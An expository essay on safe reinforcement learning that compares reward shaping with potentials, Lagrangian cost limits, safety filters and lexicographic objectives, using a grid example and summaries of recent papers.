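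Apart from time limits, Cart Pole episodes end in failure and Mountain Car episodes end in success. A negative constant adds reward to either ending. In a task with both a goal and a fatal hazard, one constant can't both encourage the agent to reach the goal and discourage it from dying. Müller and Kudenko didn't test such a task or count visits to hazards.

### Loops that keep the agent from the goal

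The agents with the lowest early death rate in LavaCrossing, 7.7%, never learned the task. They received a bonus whenever the straight-line potential rose but no penalty when it fell. Like Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent, they could collect the bonus repeatedly, in this case by going back and forth. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that stepping between two neighbouring cells forever could be worth about 2.0, while reaching the goal is worth at most 1.

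None of the 20 runs with this bonus, ten in each grid, learned to reach the goal. When the trained agents always took their preferred action, they looped in nearly every episode. They probably died less often because they spent their time collecting the bonus and seldom tried to cross. A low number of hazard visits is therefore a good result only if the agent also learns the task.

Some agents with a proper potential also got stuck, which is harder to explain. In SimpleCrossing with the 5 × 5 view, three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned, while all ten unshaped runs learned. A negative potential gives the agent a small reward for staying put. At the starting distance here, that reward is 0.01 per step, or 3.24 undiscounted over a 324-step episode. In the failed runs, episodes that timed out did collect more undiscounted reward than episodes that reached the goal,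 about 2.6 compared with 2.1.

To test this explanation, Khabibullaev and Dandekar ran ten more agents with 1 added to the potential, so that the agent lost reward by staying put. Two still never learned, and loops were about as common as before, so the reward for staying put can't be the whole cause. The critic may have had trouble learning the potential from such a small view, or the rescaling of rewards may have interfered, but Khabibullaev and Dandekar didn't test either possibility. They chose to run the additional agents after seeing the first results and treat the experiment as exploratory.

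### Habits that agents form early

A policy that protects an agent early in training can persist after it stops being useful. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to run. An episode ended with a large penalty if the robot tipped too far, spun too fast or hit itself. Without shaping, the robot learned to run with its legs turned inward. Jeon and colleagues think this gave it more sideways stability, which helped it avoid these endings at first. The gait remained after training, and the robot often fell in fast turns.

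Jeon and colleagues then added rewards for an upright body, a target height and symmetrical legs. These corrected the gait both as direct rewards and as potentials. In principle, a potential can help only by changing which gait the agent finds. However, they left γ out of the shaping formula because including it could make learning unstable, and they acknowledge that strict policy invariance no longer holds.

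The potential sped up the robot's learning only slightly, but when the shaping weights ranged from a tenth to ten times their tuned values, agents with potentials performed far more consistently than agents with direct rewards. This consistency could help a designer who has only a rough idea of how large a value to assign each danger level, although the robot's shaping rewards concerned posture, not hazards.

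### Two potentials for the same safety rule

Equally coarse potentials can also lead to very different results. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) tests two such potentials in a 15 × 15 grid where 10% of moves slip. The agent learns one policy for the task and a backup policy that minimizes the chance of breaking a safety rule. The backup takes over whenever the task policy proposes an action that seems too risky.

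A small automaton tracks how close the agent is to breaking the rule. It has a few stages, one of which means the agent has broken it. Both potentials assign each stage one value, regardless of where the agent is on the grid, and add the difference to the cost that the backup policy minimizes.

The first potential, called automated shaping, comes from solving a simplified task on the stages alone and assigns higher costs to stages nearer a violation. With this potential, learning became somewhat unstable and the agent settled on a suboptimal policy. The second potential counts the steps from each stage back to the initial one, which encourages the agent to return there quickly. Learning was more stable, and the agent reached the optimal policy.

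The contrast was stronger for an ordinary Q-learning agent that subtracts the cost from its reward. With automated shaping, it fell back on the safest behaviour and earned no reward. With the step count, it became safer and better at the task. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the difficulty of balancing reward against penalties, since small changes in the cost can upset that balance. But if the shaping costs had cancelled as the theorem requires, they couldn't have made inactivity optimal. Either the agent got stuck while learning or the costs didn't cancel, and the learning curves alone can't show which.

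The policy invariance theorem doesn't cover the more successful potential as written, because the theorem requires bounded potentials and this one is infinite at the stage where the agent has broken the rule. The paper also describes the automaton inconsistently, giving it 22 stages in the description of the experiment but elsewhere giving this rule 4 stages and a stricter rule 22. The results come from a single grid, so they don't establish that step counts are generally better.

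### Penalties and blocked actions during training

Direct penalties don't guarantee safe exploration either, because the agent first has to learn how to avoid them. Goodall and Belardinelli also trained agents on Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers. One rule required the submarine to surface only with a diver aboard, keep its oxygen from running out and avoid enemies. The table compares an agent without safety measures, one with a penalty that adjusts during training, and one with a backup policy. Each figure is an average over five runs.

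| Safety measure | Game score | Violations per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,440 | 5.3 |
| Adjustable penalty | 706 | 9.8 |
| Backup policy | 3,140 | 4.4 |

The agent with the penalty broke the rule almost twice as often as the agent without it. Goodall and Belardinelli note that following this rule is close to playing the game well. An agent that plays badly will therefore break it often, and the penalty seems to have made the agent play worse. A second rule required the agent to return to the surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The penalty reduced violations of this rule from 17.9 to 1.9, but the score again fell sharply, to 580.

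Blocking actions can reduce violations without relying on the agent to learn from a penalty. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper, tests a method that learns which actions are forbidden in each state and blocks them. The share of training episodes with a violation stayed lower than under PPO, whether or not PPO used an adjustable penalty, and soon fell close to zero. Most violations came early, before the method had learned which actions to block.

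Larger tests could show whether guidance towards a goal generally increases hazard visits. *SB-TRPO* (2025) reports that the goal tasks in Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated robot tasks, already reward movement towards the goal and count contact with hazards separately. Researchers could train the same agents with and without the movement reward and compare how often they touch a hazard before they learn the task.

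## Keeping the cost of a hazard apart from guidance

A potential gives no lasting protection from a hazard that the base reward ignores, and adjusting a direct penalty to help learning changes the task. A designer can avoid both problems by specifying the cost of a hazard separately from the guidance that labels provide.

### A real cost plus a label-based potential

In the three-route grid, this means deducting the true damage from the base reward and giving all four hazard cells a potential of −2. As shown earlier, the agent then still takes the middle route, even though the detector has only one "danger" label. On entering the first mild cell, it loses 0.2 for the damage and 1.8 as a shaping warning, but later shaping rewards offset the warning.

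The designer can now change the deduction and the potential separately. If an inspection shows that mild cells do more damage than expected, the designer raises the deduction in the base reward. If the agent is learning slowly, the designer can try another potential without checking the routes again. The base reward alone is the right measure of the trained agent in both cases.

The penalty for a hazard doesn't have to depend on its category label. A robot might have a force sensor that measures every impact and a camera that only sorts obstacles into two classes. The sensor reading can set the penalty after an impact, while the camera's label sets the potential before it. The penalty is then accurate even though the guidance is coarse. If the designer has only labels, the penalty has to depend on them too, and merged or misplaced labels can again make the wrong route optimal.

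### A potential used as the objective

Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, use a potential as the objective itself. Their system, medR, has a language model write reward functions for treating intensive-care patients, and agents then learn from hospital records. The potential Φ is higher when a patient's vital signs and laboratory values are close to healthy, and it gives old measurements less weight. The reward is

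γΦ(s', t + 1) − Φ(s, t) − λC(a),

where t is the time in hours, C(a) is the cost of the treatment given and λ is its weight. There is no reward for survival.

Xu and colleagues don't claim policy invariance. They point out that it is useful only if the base reward already defines ideal behaviour. In their view, a reward based on mortality does not, because an agent can pursue survival through harmful overtreatment, and a patient may survive poor care or die despite good care. They therefore use deaths to check candidate reward functions rather than to train the agent.

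However, the potentials still cancel, leaving a total of γ^T Φ(s_T, T) − Φ(s₀, 0) over T hours, so the agent can affect only the final potential and the treatment costs. If a programmer set the final potential to zero, as the invariance theorem requires, the best policy would be to treat as little as possible.

medR also makes the potential fade with time. The paper's sample function for sepsis halves it every 48 hours. Over the 72 hours of each sepsis record, and with γ = 0.99, the patient's final condition keeps only about 17% of its weight. Xu and colleagues argue that fading pushes the agent to stabilise patients early. But in a record of fixed length, the agent loses the reward for an early improvement again as the potential fades, so the total depends on the patient's condition at the end and not on when it improved.

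For sepsis, medR's best policy had an estimated score of −12.4, compared with −45.3 for a policy trained on survival alone. For dialysis, the scores were almost equal, at −34.7 and −35.0. The estimates are based on a reward function written by another language model, so they aren't evidence that fewer patients would die.

### Limits instead of prices

Designers often have a clearer idea of how often an event is acceptable than of what it costs. A constrained decision process lets them state this directly. The agent maximises its return J_R subject to

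J_k ≤ d_k for every label k,

where J_k is the expected discounted cost for that label and d_k is its limit.

*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) proposes a cost of 1 whenever a specified event occurs and 0 otherwise. After rescaling, the limit on this cost becomes a limit on how often the event occurs, such as being in lava for at most 1% of the time. The designer no longer has to decide how large a penalty to give for a step into lava.

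Roy and colleagues first tried to get the same behaviour from direct penalties. An agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty sizes for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. With only the marker requirement, the agent met it at all seven penalty sizes. With lava added, 2 of the 49 combinations led the agent to meet both requirements and still perform well on the main task. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did.

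This shows how quickly trial and error becomes impractical. Suitable penalties may still exist, since the search covered only seven values for each and the agents may not have learned the optimal policy.

#### How a multiplier finds the penalty

A common way to enforce a limit is to let the program adjust the penalty during training. For one label, the quantity to optimise is

L = J_R − λ(J_C − d),

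where λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. Training repeats these steps:

1. The agent trains on the reward R − λC, so λ acts as a direct penalty.
2. The program measures the cost J_C.
3. It adds a small multiple of J_C − d to λ, but never lets λ fall below zero.

The penalty grows if the agent exceeds the limit and shrinks if it stays below, and a smaller penalty lets the agent focus more on its main task.

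Suppose the base reward in the grid is only the 10 at the goal, and the detector can tell severe cells from mild ones. The designer will accept the short route on one trip in ten. Each short trip has a discounted count of 1.71 severe entries, so the limit is 0.171. If λ changes by 0.2 times the excess, and the agent learns its best route in every round, training goes like this:

| Round | Penalty λ | Agent takes | Severe entries, discounted | Change in λ |
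|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Short | 1.71 | +0.31 |
| 2 | 0.31 | Short | 1.71 | +0.31 |
| 3 | 0.62 | Short | 1.71 | +0.31 |
| 4 | 0.92 | Middle | 0 | −0.03 |
| 5 | 0.89 | Middle | 0 | −0.03 |
| 6 | 0.86 | Middle | 0 | −0.03 |
| 7 | 0.82 | Middle | 0 | −0.03 |
| 8 | 0.79 | Short | 1.71 | +0.31 |

The designer never had to calculate the penalty of 0.81 at which the agent switches routes. Because λ rises nine times as fast as it falls, the agent ends up taking the short route in one round out of ten. This meets the limit on average, but no single round uses exactly the whole allowance. A policy that uses exactly the allowance has to choose at random, taking the short route 10% of the time. Roy and colleagues note that constrained tasks can require such random policies, whereas an ordinary decision process always has an optimal policy without randomness.

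With a limit of zero, λ would rise past 0.81 and stay there, because nothing would lower it. The result is an ordinary direct penalty whose size the program sets automatically. The agent still enters severe cells in the first rounds of training, so the limit applies only to the trained policy.

Xu and colleagues compare medR's treatment cost to a Lagrange multiplier. But their λ doesn't change with how much treatment the agent gives, so it penalizes treatment without enforcing a limit on it.

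#### One limit for unlike hazards

If the detector has only one "danger" label, the short and middle routes have the same count of 1.71. A limit that allows the middle route on every trip also allows the short route, and the agent takes the short one because it is faster.

A stricter limit doesn't help. With a limit of 0.171, the agent does best by taking the short route on 10% of trips and the long route on the rest. The designer may have meant the limit to allow for minor damage, but the agent uses all of it on severe cells because they save the most time. With the true damage counted, this policy returns 4.18, which is worse than always taking the long route (4.78) or the middle one (5.56).

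Setting separate limits for the two classes solves this without an estimate of the damage. With a limit of zero on severe cells and no limit on mild ones, the middle route is optimal whether a severe cell does 3 damage or 7.

Detector errors still distort the count. If the detector misses severe cells on 30% of visits, a measured count of 0.171 means a true count of 0.244, or about one short trip in seven. With no misses but false alarms on 5% of other cells, even the middle route has a measured count of about 0.20, so no policy can meet the limit of 0.171 and λ keeps growing.

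Roy and colleagues tested the effect of such growth by requiring an agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible. After 7.5 million steps, they replaced this requirement with a limit the agent could meet. With an ordinary multiplier, the penalty kept growing until learning collapsed. Learning stayed stable when the multipliers were rescaled so that they and the weight on the main reward always summed to 1.

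#### Several limits at once

With five limits and rescaled multipliers, the agents met every limit but failed at the main task. They had found a trivial way to stay within the limits and couldn't improve at the task without temporarily breaking one.

Roy and colleagues then added a sixth requirement, that the agent reach the goal in 99% of episodes. When the agent fell short, this requirement's multiplier also increased the weight on the main reward. Agents trained this way met the limits and reached the goal. The method also worked with four limits on a larger and more realistic map, although training took up to 50 million steps. The agents were characters in simulated game worlds, where breaking a limit during training does no harm.

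#### A penalty that starts below the limit

Multipliers can make the policy swing back and forth across the limit, as they do in the grid. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method called IP3O that rewards the agent for staying a little below the limit. If x is the amount by which the estimated cost exceeds the limit, the penalty is η times

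- x, if x is zero or more;
- α(exp(x/α) − 1), if x is negative.

Above the limit, every extra unit of cost adds η to the penalty. Below it, the incentive to reduce cost fades smoothly. With α = 0.5, the incentive is 37% as strong half a unit below the limit as at the limit, and 14% as strong one unit below. The fade is meant to keep the agent from becoming so cautious that it neglects the task.

The strength η is fixed, so the designer again has to choose its size. Hazra and colleagues state that the method solves the constrained task if η is at least as large as the multiplier at the solution. This can't be exactly right when η is larger, because the incentive just below the limit then outweighs the return the agent gives up. In the grid with the limit of 0.171, the correct multiplier is 0.81. With η = 1 and α = 0.5, the best policy would take the short route on about 4% of trips instead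 of 10%. Another of their theorems bounds the error that such approximations can cause.

They compared IP3O with eight other safe-learning methods and ordinary PPO, using a cost limit of 25 throughout:

| Tasks | α | Limit violations with IP3O |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots with a speed limit | 0.5 | lowest overall |
| Safety Gymnasium navigation | 0.1 | slightly above the best method |
| Bullet Safety Gymnasium | 1.0 | lowest overall |

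Some competing methods earned higher returns but broke the limit. On two of the speed-limited robots, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 raised rewards but led to frequent violations, while raising it above 0.5 added little safety. IP3O therefore removes some instability, but the designer also has to tune α.

### Filters that replace unsafe actions

Some hazards are unacceptable at any frequency. A safety filter checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces it if it is unsafe. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that this interference need not make the agent worse at its task, which has been a concern among designers.

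Their theorem concerns the largest set of states in which the agent can remain forever without any chance of failure. An action is safe if all of its possible outcomes lie in this set. A perfect filter has two properties:

- Whatever the agent proposes, the filter outputs a safe action.
- If the proposed action is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged.

Suppose such a filter exists, every episode starts inside the safe set, rewards are bounded, and the environment's rules don't change. Then the agent never fails, even while learning. An algorithm that converges on ordinary tasks also converges on the filtered one. If a policy's return is within ε of the best in the filtered task, running it through the same filter gives a return within ε of the best that any completely safe policy can achieve.

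The filter replaces each unsafe action the agent proposes with a safe one and keeps every safe action available, so the agent has exactly the choices that a safe policy has. The filter must stay in place after training, because the agent may have learned to propose unsafe actions that the filter always replaced.

In the grid, a filter that detects severe cells blocks the short route. The agent then takes the middle route even if the base reward contains only the goal. A filter with a single "danger" label also blocks the middle route, which leaves only the long one. If the label does not cover the severe cells, the filter leaves the short route open. The theorem guarantees the best safe behaviour only for the set of failures that the designer has defined.

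Random outcomes can make the requirement very strict. An action that leads to failure one time in a million is as unacceptable as one that always does. In a grid where any move might slip sideways, the agent could never pass next to lava, and the safe set might not include a route to the goal.

A designer can combine these methods, using a filter to block severe hazards, penalties in the base reward to account for mild ones, and a potential to guide learning. Since the filtered task is an ordinary decision process, potential-based shaping leaves its optimal policies unchanged too.

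#### Results in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a target without hitting pillars or a surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it received more reward for driving fast along a circle inside a wall. They ran each method five times, with 100,000 steps for Goal and 150,000 for Circle.

One filter used a neural network's estimate of whether a state was safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by a backup policy, and allowed the action only if the car could still stop safely. The simulation-based filter had no violations in either task. The network-based filter had some, but fewer than both an ordinary learner whose episodes ended on a violation and a constrained learner called CPO.

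The filtered agents also matched or exceeded the comparison methods' final returns. In the Circle task, the car learned faster and earned a higher return with the simulating filter than with any other method, probably because it wasted less time on actions that would have driven it into the wall.

These results support the claim that filtering need not hurt performance, but the filter was not perfect. It simulates only a fixed time ahead with one backup policy, so it may reject some safe actions. It also needs a simulator that predicts the car's movements correctly, which the designer of a real robot may not have.

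A related paper, *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (2023), uses automata theory to give a necessary and sufficient condition on the designer's specification for optimality to be preserved when a supervisor restricts the agent during learning.

### Separate objectives

Labels often rank hazards reliably but don't reliably show how much worse one is than another. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms that need only a ranking. The agent maximises one reward signal, then maximises the next among the policies that are best for the one before, and so on. The researchers prove that their algorithms converge to policies that are optimal in this sense, and apply them to safety constraints.

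Suppose the agent's first priority in the grid is to avoid severe cells and its second is the reward at the goal. It rejects the short route and takes the middle one. If the designer adds "avoid mild cells" between these priorities, the agent takes the long route, however much time crossing the mild cells would save. The designer can therefore use a priority order instead of penalty sizes, but the order can't express that a mild hazard is worth crossing to save a lot of time but not to save a little.

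*Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (2021) uses a potential to measure how much an agent changes its environment, and treats this impact as a separate objective. This suits lasting damage because, without discounting, the differences in potential add up to the final potential minus the initial one. An agent that moves a vase and puts it back therefore has no net impact, but a hazard that the agent enters and leaves unharmed would not count either. The final potential must also keep its value, because the agent needs it to take its impact into account.

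Potentials can still serve purely as guidance when there are several objectives. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping Preserves Pareto Optimal Policies* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2017) proves that potential-based shaping doesn't change the true Pareto front, the set of outcomes where no objective can improve without another getting worse.

In a constrained task, adding the potential to the reward shifts every policy's return by the same constant, so the best policy within the limit stays the same. Adding it to the cost shifts every policy's measured cost by −Φ(s₀), which can change which policies meet the limit. If the start state has a potential of 1, all measured costs fall by 1, and a limit of 0.171 would allow an actual cost of 1.171. The designer must lower the limit by the same amount or give the start state a potential of zero.

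#### One reward or several signals

*ROSARL* opposes this split. It argues that a cost function can be as hard to specify as a reward, and that designers should improve the reward they already have. This follows the reward hypothesis, which holds that a single number, summed over time, can express any goal. *ROSARL* also objects that constrained methods often exceed their cost limits in practice, and its robot experiments support this.

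Roy and colleagues reply that even if a suitable reward always exists, it may be too complicated for a person to write. Their failed search through 343 penalty combinations is evidence of this. In *Scalar Reward is Not Enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2023) also reject the broader claim that maximising a single reward is enough for general intelligence.

In the grid, no single penalty can ensure that the agent takes the short route on just one trip in ten. If the penalty is below 0.81, the agent always takes the short route, and if it is above 0.81, the agent never does. At exactly 0.81, taking it on one trip in ten is optimal, but so is taking it every time.

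Honari, Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, criticise constrained methods for depending on a carefully tuned safety limit. Their method, SORL, builds safety into the reward by multiplying each positive reward by 1 − λQ, where Q is the estimated discounted chance of a future failure. With λ = 1 and Q = 0.3, a reward of 10 becomes 7. In seven simulated robot environments, they report considerably fewer violations than six other methods, with higher or competitive returns. But the designer still has to choose how aggressive the agent should be, which determines λ.

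For hazards with category labels, the second signal takes little extra work. *ROSARL* also requires unsafe states to be identified before it can penalise them, and the same labels provide the 0-or-1 cost that Roy and colleagues use. The designer still has to set the limit, which is easier to choose than a penalty if an acceptable accident rate is known, but not if the designer would have to guess both.
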